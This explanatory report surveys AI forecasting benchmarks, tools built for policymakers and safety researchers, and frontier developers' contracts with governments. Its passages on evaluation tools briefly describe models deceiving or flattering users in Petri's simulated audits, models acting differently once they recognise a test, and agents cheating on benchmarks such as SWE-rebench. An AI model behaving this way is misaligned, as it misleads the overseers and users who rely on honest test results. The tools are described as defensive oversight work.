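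In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* ranked a system from Cassi, a small forecasting firm, above all other AI entries. The system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters it. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces the final answer. On market questions, the system ranked above the median superforecaster.

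Two frontier developers, xAI and Google DeepMind, had also entered systems that were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Tests comparing each system's accuracy with the superforecasters' gave p-values of 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the developers' entries. These tests do not establish that Cassi was more accurate than those entries. The human forecasts were from 2024, and the Institute planned to collect new ones in fall 2026.

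The developers' entries matter because a company that owns the model can also build the scaffolding, and may know about the next model before anyone else. So far these advantages have not shut out smaller firms. For a time, a Google DeepMind entry was the only one to rank above the superforecasters on dataset questions in ForecastBench's preliminary results. By mid-July, 17 entries did, and the top three were from Torchcast, a company that combines models it trained itself with commercially available ones. It can therefore use the developers' new releases while competing with them.

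### The market price as a rival

Critics have questioned how much forecasting skill the ForecastBench scores measure. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that some market questions are easy to settle from public records, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July ever recorded. It also points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices, which suggests that the model may have copied them. Good Judgment sells human superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the dispute, but anyone can check both points.

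ForecastBench shows entrants the market price for each question as it stood ten days before the forecasts are due. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated what an entrant would score by submitting that price unchanged. The scores below come from an index based on the Brier score, the average squared gap across questions between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower Brier scores are better, but the index reverses the scale so that higher is better.

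| Forecasts on market questions | Index |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50.0 |
| ForecastBench's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The price itself | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

Dominus tested 527 entries against the price. Of these, 442 did significantly worse, and none did demonstrably better once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. The correction is necessary because some entries in so large a group will beat the price by luck. Only the superforecasters and Cassi came close to passing this strict test, and both would pass if tested alone (p = 0.017 and p = 0.004, respectively). Dominus thinks it fair to report those separate results because others had singled out these two before the analysis.

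The critique doesn't affect the comparison between Cassi and the superforecasters, since both had seen the market price. But it does reduce how much a forecasting tool appears to add for someone who can look up that price for free. Cassi's index is 25 points above that of the baseline models without the price, but less than 6 points above that of the price itself. A builder whose users mostly ask about elections or interest rates should therefore compare the tool with the market price.

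Many questions that officials or charities face have no prediction market. For those questions, the general model is the more relevant comparison, and the 51.5 in the table probably understates its ability, because ForecastBench's baseline models had no access to news. An ordinary chatbot that can search the web would be a fairer comparison.

### Questions the tournaments leave out

Tournament questions are public, precisely worded and mostly about the next few months. Metaculus knows of no benchmark that has tested bots on an organisation's internal questions, such as whether a project will finish on time, using its private documents. It warns that bots could be notably worse at such questions, because developers initially train most models on public data. A specialised tool might have a larger lead on these questions because it can read the documents, or a smaller one because its developers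 have had no scores to improve it with.

Policy questions are often conditional, such as what will happen to crime or employment if a government adopts a measure. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions in about 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Researchers Alexander interviewed in November 2026 thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions, and were preparing a new benchmark.

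Showing that the measure caused the change is even harder, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. The Institute is therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and replay the rest. Results from the game may not fully apply to real policy.

Forecasts about AI have been poor even on ordinary questions. Alexander writes that in summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. The Millennium Problems are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Alexander counts this forecast among a series that underestimated AI progress. A system that forecasts elections and petrol prices well may therefore be a poor guide for the people most worried about advanced AI.

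The nine-month figure is even less informative about tools that do not forecast. Much forecasting scaffolding fetches recent news and averages several attempts, steps that remain useful when the model changes. In the data-science competitions described earlier, a single session with the model did better than elaborate scaffolding, possibly because developers already train their models for such work. Scaffolding could lose its advantage in forecasting too if developers train general models on large numbers of resolved questions.

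Builders of forecasting bots also learn within months whether a change has helped. The makers of a policy analysis tool may never find out so clearly, and could keep maintaining scaffolding after the general model works better without it.

Accuracy may also no longer limit how useful these systems are. Metaculus now thinks the main obstacle is getting forecasts into the email, chat and planning documents that organisations already use. De Neufville adds that the probability of a single outcome is of limited use to decision-makers, who also need to know why it is likely and what would change it.

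## Serving a few people whose decisions matter

One way to make a tool fit how people actually decide is to build it for very few of them. The rule to serve a small group, such as senior officials or the leaders of frontier developers, rests on four claims:

- The group is too small for a large company to design a product for it.
- Its needs differ from the public's, so a product made for everybody serves it badly.
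- Its decisions matter so much that even a modest improvement is worth the cost of the tool.
- A team from outside can win its trust and attention.

### Who supports the rule

Lukas Finnveden's 2024 essay for Forethought mainly supports the claim about important decisions. Finnveden expects frontier developers and governments to have the newest models when AI starts to transform society, and so a big advantage in building epistemic tools. They will also make the decisions Finnveden most wants to be well informed. Finnveden therefore recommends impressing both groups early with what such tools can do, so that they begin to invest and prepare. Finnveden also thinks tools should be developed in close contact with their users, and considers AI company staff important customers.

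80,000 Hours recommends studying what particular users want, designing interfaces that appeal to decision-makers, and addressing worries about privacy and security. Somebody also has to fit the tool into the way an institution already makes decisions and teach its staff to use it. 80,000 Hours suggests that some people join government agencies or international bodies now, keep up with the technology, and later help introduce such tools from the inside.

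A builder can reach the same rule by starting with the audience. The builder chooses a group with enough influence or members to make a difference, finds out where its reasoning goes wrong, and only then decides what software would help. The general public can qualify because of its size. The main reason to prefer a ministry or a few legislators is that they are probably much easier to inform about a subject as complicated as AI than a whole electorate is. The main reason not to is that officials answer to voters, and voters who cannot follow the subject cannot hold them to account.

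High stakes can make a modest improvement to a few decisions worth its cost, but not if officials never follow the advice or would have reached the same decisions without it. Suppose a team that costs £1 million a year advises on ten decisions a year, each with £500 million at stake. Its advice would improve each outcome by 1%, or £5 million, but officials follow it only one time in ten. The team is then worth £5 million a year, five times its cost. If the officials' general assistant would have given them nine tenths of the same improvement, the team adds only £500,000 a year, half its cost.

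### Small groups already use general assistants

A general assistant can serve a group it wasn't designed for. In spring 2026, the Association for Public Policy Analysis and Management, an American professional body, surveyed 322 of its members. PolicyViz (2026) reports that 84% had used a general assistant for research or policy analysis in the past year. Nearly two thirds used one at least weekly and a third used one daily. Members who like AI may have been more likely to respond, and the figures do not show how good the resulting work was. Still, a team that builds a tool for policy analysts has to beat a product that most of them already use.

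Specialists may also have access to a strong general product without using its most helpful part. When Anthropic surveyed social scientists, 81% had used generative AI in their research, but only 20% regularly used a coding agent, a program such as Claude Code that writes and runs code on the user's computer. Anthropic sells one of these agents, so it has a reason to draw attention to the gap. If the gap is real, a small team might help social scientists more by teaching them to use a coding agent than by building them another tool. The teaching would lose its value as the agents became easier to use or more familiar.

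Senior officials are few, but they work for governments, which buy software for whole departments and already buy from frontier developers. Redbox became redundant because companies offered products across government, even though nobody designed a rival for its particular users. A small audience therefore protects a project only if no larger group needs the same thing.

### Needs that a better model does not meet

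When a general model improves, a ministry gets better search, summaries and first drafts at about the same time as the public. A tool that offers the ministry little beyond these will soon add nothing.

Other needs come from the user's organisation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described its own needs in unusual detail in its *Engineering Playbook*, a guide to the systems behind its tests published in June 2026. AISI explains that testing requires somewhere to run untrusted code, a way to manage and audit researchers' calls to model providers, the computing power to host models, and working practices that connect all this. Much of it is rarely documented, and every team that attempts serious testing develops it from scratch.

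A more capable model could write much of the code for such systems. The organisation would still have to decide which confidential records may be shared outside it, who has to approve a request, and how long to keep logs, and it would still be responsible for the result. If an official recommends cutting a grant based on an AI analysis, a minister may ask where a figure came from, and the official needs a record of the sources and steps as well as a plausible answer.

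Users may also need someone they can ask for help. Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, describes this kind of support in *Apollo is adopting Inspect*. During a three-month trial of Inspect, AISI's software for running tests, Apollo often got good answers to complex questions within minutes or hours. The developers added many features the morning after Apollo asked for them. A large company is unlikely to give a customer of Apollo's size that much attention.

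A tool that meets these needs can stay useful as models improve, but companies that sell access controls, audit logs and support with their own products could still replace it. A builder should therefore ask whether the next model will meet a need, and whether the need is too particular for a supplier to meet in its next contract.

### What AI safety researchers use

Researchers who test AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour are a good case for checking the rule, because there are few of them, their results can inform a company's decision to release a model, and their main tools are public. Much of their work is running evaluations, which are structured tests of a model, and reading the transcripts, which record everything the model wrote and did during a test.

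The tools come from several kinds of organisation. AISI is part of the British government and Anthropic is a frontier developer. Meridian Labs and Transluce are nonprofits that specialise in testing AI systems, and METR is a research group that measures what AI agents can do.

| Tool | What it does | Who built it | Who develops it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Runs evaluations | AISI | AISI and Meridian Labs |
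| Vivaria | Runs evaluations | METR | METR, which is reducing its work on new features |
| Inspect Scout | Analyses transcripts | AISI and Meridian Labs | AISI and Meridian Labs |
| Docent | Analyses transcripts | Transluce | Transluce |
| Petri | Uses AI models to test another model's behaviour | Anthropic | Meridian Labs |

AISI released Inspect as open-source software in May 2024, and it has since replaced tools that other groups had built for themselves. METR explains in *Vivaria* that it is moving its own work to Inspect and recommends that new projects consider doing the same. Apollo Research also gave up its own software, even though that software was designed more narrowly and met Apollo's needs more efficiently. Apollo expected the move to take weeks, and knew that it would have less say over the design and might wait longer for new features.

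Apollo moved anyway because several groups were separately solving the same problems, such as how to build secure sandboxes (sealed-off environments where an AI agent can act without doing damage). Converting its tests into its partners' formats had also been painful. Apollo expected Inspect to gain features that would have taken Apollo months to build. Vivaria and Apollo's own software had been made for very few users, and a shared tool from a better-funded public body overtook them. Apollo did not cite general models as a reason for the move.

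Inspect Evals, a companion library to Inspect with more than 200 ready-made evaluations, lacked secure funding despite having important users. The nonprofit Arcadia Impact runs the library, and its users include AISI, METR and CAISI, the US government's centre for AI testing. In a funding request on Manifund, a website where donors support charitable projects, the library's team said it expected £53,000 from an AISI contract for three months' work and asked for a further $50,000 to bridge a gap.

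### How transcript tools changed as models improved

General models have affected transcript reading much more directly. CAISI had evaluated too many models for its staff to check every transcript for cheating, so it built a system on Inspect in which language models reviewed them. Better models make such a system more useful because they can notice more in each transcript. But CAISI's example suggests that a capable team with shared software may not need a separate product.

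Inspect Scout divides the work among scanners, functions that each look for one thing in a transcript. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* gives examples of scanners for refusals, signs that a model has identified the task as a test, and attempts to use unavailable tools. These checks matter because a model that refuses a task or meets a fault in the test can look less capable than it is. Researchers compare a sample of each scanner's results with correct labels before relying on that scanner. For questions of judgement, such as whether an answer was harmful, they may need several people to label the sample.

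Docent combines database queries with calls to a language model. In an example from Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, part of the tool's documentation, a query selects 100 transcripts, and a model reads each one and summarises any mistakes the agent made. Another query gathers the summaries, and a final call to a model sorts them into five to ten groups. People now usually tell a general coding agent what they want to know, and it writes the analysis as a short program, so they seldom write the queries by hand.

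General models thus took over some of the work Docent's users had done, and Transluce expanded Docent's role in checking the models' work. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) warns that coding agents may misread data, make unjustified assumptions or choose examples that support a misleading story. Because these mistakes do not show in the final answer, Docent displays each step so a person can inspect it, cites evidence for the model's claims, and can wait for approval before it runs a reading. In a demonstration with Claude Code, Transluce took about 15 minutes to find cases of cheating on SWE-rebench, a test of whether agents can resolve recent software problems.

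Transluce sells this kind of checking and gives no error rate for the coding agents, so it is hard to know how much the checking adds. If the agents become reliable, fewer users will want to inspect every step, but researchers who must convince a regulator or a sceptical colleague will still need a record of how they reached their conclusion.

People outside safety research also need such tools. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, the tool can read records from commercial logging products such as LangSmith and W&B Weave. Transluce's *Welcome to Docent* addresses teams that want to improve their agents, for example by adjusting prompts or comparing versions of a model during training. This wider market could help pay for the tools, but it also gives companies a reason to build competing ones.

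Donations have paid for most of Transluce's work. In a late-2025 appeal to donors, Transluce said more than 25 organisations had used Docent, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, METR and the investment firm Bridgewater. About 20% of Transluce's funding was earned revenue, and it hoped to raise $11 million that year. The 20% covers all of Transluce, which also does research, so it does not show whether Docent could pay for itself.

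### Whether developers filled the niche themselves

Frontier developers have built some tools for safety researchers because their own staff do this research. Anthropic launched Petri in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Petri, one AI model, the auditor, simulates situations in which the model under test might deceive or flatter a user or cooperate with a harmful request. Another, the judge, scores the transcripts. A model that recognises a test may behave differently, so an addition to Petri makes the tests more realistic by using the instructions and scaffolding the tested model normally works with.

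Anthropic offered all this as open-source software, and AISI made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. A charity developing a similar tool would have lost much of its reason to continue. The small number of safety researchers who might use the tool would not have protected the charity from this competition, because Anthropic was building for its own employees and could share the result at little extra cost.

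Anthropic then gave the project to Meridian Labs, as Mitchell (2026) reported on 8 May in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*. Anthropic wanted people across the industry to see Petri's results as neutral, which would be easier if no AI developer controlled the tool. An independent nonprofit therefore still had a role after a developer had built the software.

Some of these tools have been used in assessments that may inform important decisions. Transluce reports that Docent contributed to the safety analysis of Claude 4 before its release, and Anthropic uses Petri to assess its newer models. However, neither organization's account identifies a release that would have gone differently without the tool.

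### Advising governments from outside

Independent groups do get work from governments. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, lists technical consultations in 2026 for the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general models. Transluce is also a contractor for that office. In the United States, CAISI's staff helped the developers of Inspect Scout design its features, according to NIST, the standards agency that CAISI is part of.

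These arrangements are good evidence that outsiders can win officials' attention, but weak evidence that the officials then decide better, because none of the three accounts connects the work to a particular decision. All three also concern the technical side of AI, in which these groups specialise. A forecasting group that wanted to advise a finance ministry would have to compete with the ministry's own economists.

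In an essay for Forethought, Finnveden worried that governments would be slower to work with than other users, and suggested improving the tools elsewhere first and offering them to governments later. Finnveden held this view weakly and would have welcomed an attempt by someone who knew governments better. Delay especially harms a tool whose main advantage is its lead. The hypothetical claim checker that launched 6 points ahead would lose its whole lead during six months of security checks and contract negotiations. Parlex closed soon after it reached the prime minister's office, which suggests that even a team inside government can run short of time.

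### Advice that nobody follows

Institutions may also ignore good advice. 80,000 Hours mentions governments and other bodies that ignored climate scientists for decades and responded ineffectively to early warnings about COVID-19. It distinguishes misunderstanding a situation from understanding it but failing to act or coordinate. A more accurate forecast mainly helps when institutions misunderstand the situation. Climate scientists had already issued warnings, so another correct forecast might have changed little.

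Forecasting has been slow to spread. In the essay for Forethought, Finnveden guessed that practices such as giving probabilities and keeping score are useful, but not enough to let newcomers who adopt them outcompete experienced professionals, so professions change their habits slowly. Finnveden expected AI forecasting to spread more easily, because people already measure AI systems with numbers and AI will eventually have many advantages over human experts.

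If officials accept AI advice only once it is clearly better than their own experts', a general model may by then be able to supply it without a specialised tool. Until then, a specialised tool is more likely to find users if it helps with work they already have to do. Consult and the business department's successor to Redbox both do this, and both outlasted the original Redbox. These are only two cases, though, and other differences may explain their survival.

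80,000 Hours warns that a group with better forecasting or negotiation tools could gain an illegitimate advantage over everyone else and, in an extreme case, use it to seize power. The most powerful groups will get the best technology by default, so builders may have to make a deliberate effort to equip others. In the essay for Forethought, Finnveden wanted AI companies, governments and opposition parties to get strong epistemic tools at about the same time, so that they could check one another. A builder who agreed might serve a parliamentary committee's staff as well as a minister's office. The committee probably has less money for software, which gives companies less reason to serve it first.

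## AI developers as direct suppliers to governments since 2025

In August 2025, Anthropic agreed with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the US government, to offer Claude to all three branches of government, including Congress. Participating agencies would pay a nominal $1 for up to a year, although Congress and the courts still had to approve the arrangement (GSA, 2025). By the end of 2025, large companies had begun to serve small groups of decision-makers in the United States, contrary to the assumption behind the rule that AI projects should serve such groups.

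### How developers entered government

| Date | Suppliers | What the US government got |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT Gov, an assistant that agencies run in their own Microsoft cloud |
| June 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Gov, models adapted for classified work |
| June 2025 | OpenAI | OpenAI for Government, which brought its government work together and offered custom national-security models |
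| July 2025 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI | Pentagon awards of up to $200 million each |
| From August 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI | Assistants for $1 or less per agency |
| December 2025 | Google | Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform |
| May 2026 | Eight companies, without Anthropic | AI services on the Pentagon's classified networks |

Many officials were using these products before the developers made government versions. *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that more than 90,000 users in over 3,500 federal, state and local agencies had sent 18 million messages since 2024, or about 200 each. Minnesota's translation office used ChatGPT to translate for residents, and scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory used it for research.

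Under the Pentagon awards, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) could pay each company up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). It committed only $1.9 million to OpenAI at first, less than 1% of that maximum, according to GovCon Wire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work*. A small builder has more reason to worry about the policy behind the awards than about their size. Under this policy, which CDAO calls "commercial-first", the Pentagon looks for products already on sale and adapts them.

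GenAI.mil brought AI developers' products to almost everyone in the Defense Department, which the administration calls the War Department. The department launched the platform on 9 December 2025 with Gemini as its first assistant (War Department, 2025). Google Cloud (2025) said the platform would serve 3 million people. The department later added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok.

By May 2026, 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil and entered tens of millions of prompts, the War Department reported when it announced the agreements for classified networks. That averages roughly 15 to 75 prompts per person over five months, so many of them may have done little more than try it. A specialised tool could still find users among these people, but they would have to choose it over the assistant already on their desktops.

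### What the developers supplied

Governments mostly bought general assistants on secure systems. ChatGPT Gov had much the same features as OpenAI's business product. Officials could upload documents, share conversations with colleagues and build customised versions of ChatGPT for particular jobs. Agencies ran it in their own clouds, so they could apply their own security and privacy rules. GenAI.mil is cleared for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret.

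Anthropic went further with Claude Gov by changing the models themselves. According to its *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), the government versions refuse less often than its ordinary models when given classified material, understand intelligence and defence documents better, are more proficient in languages that matter to national security, and interpret cybersecurity data better. Anthropic based the government versions on feedback from agencies that already used its models.

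An outside team that builds scaffolding around an ordinary model would struggle to match what a developer can supply directly to a government. The team can give the model better instructions and more documents, but if the model still refuses to discuss a classified report, only the developer can easily retrain it. The team would also need security clearances to find out what its users wanted.

Even so, Anthropic relied on a 2024 deal with Palantir and Amazon Web Services, which ran the secure software and cloud services, to get Claude onto classified networks (Fortune, 2026). Smaller companies also sell infrastructure that lets organisations use large models on confidential data without exposing it to unauthorised people. Such infrastructure remains useful when the model changes, but these companies already provide it for profit.

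Developers have said much less about providing analysis for a particular decision. Anthropic describes Claude Gov as a set of models with possible uses in strategic planning, intelligence analysis and threat assessment. OpenAI (2025) came closer with its Pentagon contract to build prototypes that would improve health care for military families, make data on programmes and purchases easier to examine, and support cyber defence. These are still broad administrative areas. A project that studied one decision in depth, such as whether to renew a weapons treaty, would offer something different, unless developers already do such work in secret.

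However, officials can increasingly build their own narrow tools. GSA (2025) describes a Google package that includes ready-made research agents and lets government staff create their own. Users of GenAI.mil deployed hundreds of thousands of agents in its first five months. Many were probably simple, but analysts who can build an adequate tool in an afternoon have less reason to wait for a charity to build a better one.

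The developers also offered personal help, which is usually an advantage of small suppliers. Anthropic promised agencies technical support, and xAI assigned engineers to work with them. OpenAI offered government customers "insight into what's coming next" so that they could plan ahead. An official who knows that a better model will arrive in three months may decide not to buy a specialized tool that will soon lose its lead over general models.

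### Assistants for a dollar or less

OpenAI made the first of the very cheap deals on 6 August 2025, offering each federal agency ChatGPT Enterprise, its product for large organisations, at $1 for the whole agency for a year (GSA, 2025). Agencies had been paying $191 per user, according to a GSA spokesperson quoted in Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. Google then charged $0.47 per agency for an offer valid through 2026, and xAI agreed with GSA to charge $0.42 for 18 months, until March 2027.

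An agency can have good reason to choose the worse product if its price is near zero. Suppose a charity's policy research tool costs $100 per user each year to run, and the charity charges that amount. The tool saves each analyst time worth $300 a year, while ChatGPT saves time worth $250. If the agency gets ChatGPT for almost nothing, it gains about $250 per analyst, compared with $200 from the charity's tool.

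| Product | Value of time saved | Gain after paying the usual price | Gain when ChatGPT is nearly free |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $250 | $59 | $250 |
| The charity's tool | $300 | $200 | $200 |

The agency gains more from the charity's tool at the usual prices but more from ChatGPT after the discount, even though neither product has changed.

The charity could give its tool away using donations. For 1,000 analysts, donors would spend $100,000 a year to save $50,000 more of the analysts' time than ChatGPT would. Before the discount, an agency that could not afford ChatGPT might have had no assistant, in which case the same donation would have saved time worth $300,000. The discount therefore reduces both the tool's counterfactual impact and its income. The donation might still be justified if the tool improves a very expensive decision, but it would be hard to justify if the tool only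 saves time.

Security approval adds to the difficulty. An agency has to check a supplier before letting staff enter sensitive documents, and a large company can spread the cost of passing those checks over millions of users. Sources told FedScoop that the low prices seemed intended to speed up adoption and push officials to approve the tools sooner. If so, the discounts helped the developers gain approvals that would remain after the low prices ended.

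The period of lowest prices has begun to end. GSA later announced a new agreement with OpenAI, due to take effect on 1 October 2026 and last 27 months, under which agencies pay for what they use at half the normal rate. GSA said agencies had wanted to try the technology before committing to a long purchasing process. It estimates that its AI agreements have saved the government $1.4 billion and widened access for about 3.5 million employees, which works out to $400 saved per employee.

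A small competitor that survived until October would again face a rival that charged more than a token price. But by then many officials would have had a year to learn ChatGPT, store their work in it and build their own versions of it, so the competitor would have to be good enough to make them switch.

The new terms might help some builders of specialised tools. A free assistant competes with these tools, but cheaper models reduce the cost of running them. If a government team builds a tool on OpenAI's models and pays for its use through the agency's account, the discount could halve what the team spends on the models. A charity could benefit in the same way by giving agencies its code to run themselves. The agreement also covers state, local and tribal governments, which have less money to build tools.

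### Government-built assistants that closed

In 2024 the US Air Force Research Laboratory released NIPRGPT, a chatbot named after the Pentagon's unclassified network, so that Air Force staff could experiment with generative AI. The laboratory expected it to be temporary. In the laboratory's *Department of the Air Force launches NIPRGPT*, chief information officer Alexis Bonnell called it "a critical bridge" while larger commercial tools went through security checks. By January 2025 the laboratory was using ChatGPT Enterprise for administration and basic coding.

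The Air Force scheduled its chatbot, NIPRGPT, to close on 31 December 2025, three weeks after GenAI.mil opened. It had planned to close the chatbot months later. According to a memo obtained by DefenseScoop, the date was tied to the end of the current contract, and users were to move their work and data to GenAI.mil or another approved system. A spokesperson told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the chatbot had been a "pathfinder" and that data on its use had informed the Pentagon's wider plans for generative AI (*Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*).

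By this account, NIPRGPT served its purpose. Staff had an approved assistant for at least a year before the department-wide one arrived, and the Pentagon learned something about what staff wanted. NIPRGPT's main advantage over commercial products was that it was allowed to run on a military network, and it lost that advantage when they got the same permission.

Redbox, the AI assistant for British civil servants, was displaced in a similar way. Neowin's *UK government says AI has been successful so far* reports that the government had already bought Microsoft packages that included comparable tools. Using them cost nothing extra, so Redbox faced much the same competition as small American suppliers did from the $1 deals, though no special agreement was involved. Redbox's developers moved to other government AI tools.

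The minister's letter that listed Redbox and Parlex among the closed pilots also named Caddy, a chatbot for advisers at the charity Citizens Advice, and Medguard, which supported pharmacists. According to Global Government Forum, a strategy expected to set out when the government should build technology and when it should buy it was postponed in the same letter. Officials were therefore deciding which tools to close before publishing general rules on building or buying.

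The official explanations for closing NIPRGPT and Redbox are about availability, cost and contracts, and include no test showing that the replacements gave better answers. A government may drop a specialised tool that is still somewhat better than its replacement, because every extra system needs staff, security checks and a budget. A builder who tracks only the accuracy of the next general model could miss this risk.

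### What the British government kept

Consult, which sorts replies to public consultations into themes, had better evidence behind it. Its makers tested it on more than 50,000 responses to the Independent Water Commission's review of the water industry. Neowin reports that Consult sorted them in about two hours for £240, or roughly half a penny per response. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. Even ten people working all 22 hours would have had only about 16 seconds per response, so the experts probably checked the themes or a sample of responses.

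The evaluation also compared Consult with two groups of experts. Consult agreed with at least one group 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. The comparison favours Consult because it could match either group.

A fairer comparison would be with a third expert group that agreed with each of the first two 55% of the time. Let t be the percentage of responses on which all three groups agree. Each pair then agrees without the third on 55 − t per cent of responses, and these separate cases cannot add up to more than 100:

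t + 3(55 − t) ≤ 100, so t ≥ 32.5

The third group matches each of the other two on 55% of responses and both on t%, so it matches at least one on 55 + 55 − t per cent, which is at most 77.5%. Consult's 83% is higher, so if agreement means choosing the same theme, Consult did at least as well as another group of such experts would have done. Matching experts doesn't prove that the themes were right, but the experts disagreed so often that many responses may have had no single correct answer.

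The government said it would continue with the tools that had the greatest public impact, and Consult's savings in time and money could support the case for keeping it. An assistant that helps thousands of people draft emails and summarise papers is much harder to evaluate. Consult also handles a whole task in a way that officials can check. An official could ask a general assistant to sort 50,000 responses, and a coding agent might now do it well, but someone would still have to show that it had treated them all consistently. As general models improve, Consult's tested procedure may become more valuable than its software.

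Like Consult, Extract survived. It turns old planning documents into digital data, and the UK government's *Innovation and prototyping* records that it became available to every local authority in England in May 2026. The Department for Business and Trade kept its own version of Redbox but replaced the blank chat box with a choice of tools for particular jobs. Dennen and Chernbumroong were adding a tool that helps negotiators find precedents in earlier trade deals.

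The government has also continued to work on one assistant that resembles a general chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, which answers the public's questions about subjects such as tax, benefits and visas. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two public pilots in which more than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions. People may treat an answer on an official website as the government's word, so the government has a strong reason to control what it says there, even though anyone can put the same questions to ChatGPT.

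### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Governments that rely on a few developers can also get into disputes with them. Anthropic's contracts ruled out using Claude for lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon that its AI contracts should allow "any lawful use". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), drawing on a later court opinion, reports that Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept this term, and that Anthropic refused on 26 February.

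On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk. Three days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by early September. President Trump also ordered all federal agencies to stop using them. GSA removed Anthropic from its main purchasing list and from USAi, a free platform on which agencies can test models from several developers. Anthropic thus lost its main route to selling to any branch of government, about half a year after it had offered Claude to all three for $1.

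Two courts then reached different conclusions. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled on a parallel designation that Hegseth had made under another law, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also blocked the government-wide ban and an order that barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

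On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude by two votes to one. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly restricted model might shut down unexpectedly and make a military operation fail. Anthropic maintains that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. It asked the full court to reconsider the ruling, as Constantin reported on 14 October in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

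The dispute showed the risk of building government tools on a single model. Builders of a tool that ran only on Claude would have had 180 days to switch it to another model or remove it from the Pentagon's systems, even if its users liked it. The appeals court's reasoning covered contractors who bring Claude into those systems as well as the Pentagon's own staff. Builders who can move their scaffolding between models have some protection, but they would still have to retest the tool and perhaps get new security approval.

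### Whether officials want a neutral adviser

An official might reasonably want advice from someone who does not sell a model, because officials may use a developer's assistant to draft rules that affect the developer or to compare the developer's products with a competitor's. A public fight between a government and a supplier gives officials more reason to think about these conflicts of interest.

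The Pentagon responded publicly by buying from more suppliers. On 1 May 2026 it announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to provide AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026) notes that the deals followed the contract dispute. The Pentagon said it wanted to prevent "AI vendor lock", or depending so heavily on one supplier that leaving becomes too difficult.

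Having several suppliers keeps the Pentagon working if one leaves, but it is a poor substitute for independent advice. Lopez writes in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that staff can now get "a first, second and third opinion" from the models on GenAI.mil. Those opinions may share mistakes, because developers train their models on much of the same public text. When the opinions differ, staff still have to decide which to believe.

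Some agencies could already use several models through neutral services before the dispute. In 2025, the US Army's workspace, powered by the company Ask Sage, gave senior military staff access to many of the latest models. USAi did the same for civilian agencies and let them compare models. These services don't favor any model, but they also don't check whether the answers are sound.

USAi also shows that such neutrality can be fragile inside government. GSA removed Claude because of the president's order and did not mention any failed test in its announcement. An independent organisation could have kept publishing comparisons that included Claude, though it could not have required agencies to read them.

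The EU AI Office's work with Epoch AI and Transluce is better evidence of demand for independent judgement. However, that work is about AI itself, where a regulator has obvious reasons not to rely on the companies it regulates.

Independence from developers would not have resolved the dispute with the Pentagon either. The Pentagon objected to a supplier restricting how the military could use a product, and it wanted the "any lawful use" wording in its AI contracts generally. A charity that refused to let its tool support mass surveillance could face the same demand and would have far less money to contest it in court.

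## Why a checker should not belong to the company it checks

A frontier developer is badly placed to check its own products. It earns more when people think its chatbot is accurate, and outsiders cannot see whether that interest influenced a rating it published. The developer could probably build better fact-checking software than any charity, since it has the newest models and far more money. But a better model would not remove that interest or make its influence visible, so an outside checker should stay useful however good the next model is.

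### How an interest can distort a true rating

A developer can mislead people without publishing anything false. Suppose its staff run five equally sensible accuracy tests on a new model, which scores 70%, 74%, 78%, 82% and 86%, an average of 78%. If the company publishes only the two best results, readers see an average of 84%. If the next model does 5 points better on every test and the company again publishes only the two best results, the true average rises to 83% and the published one to 89%, which is still 6 points too high.

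Staff also decide how to word the questions, what counts as an error and when to run the test. They may believe they are being fair each time.

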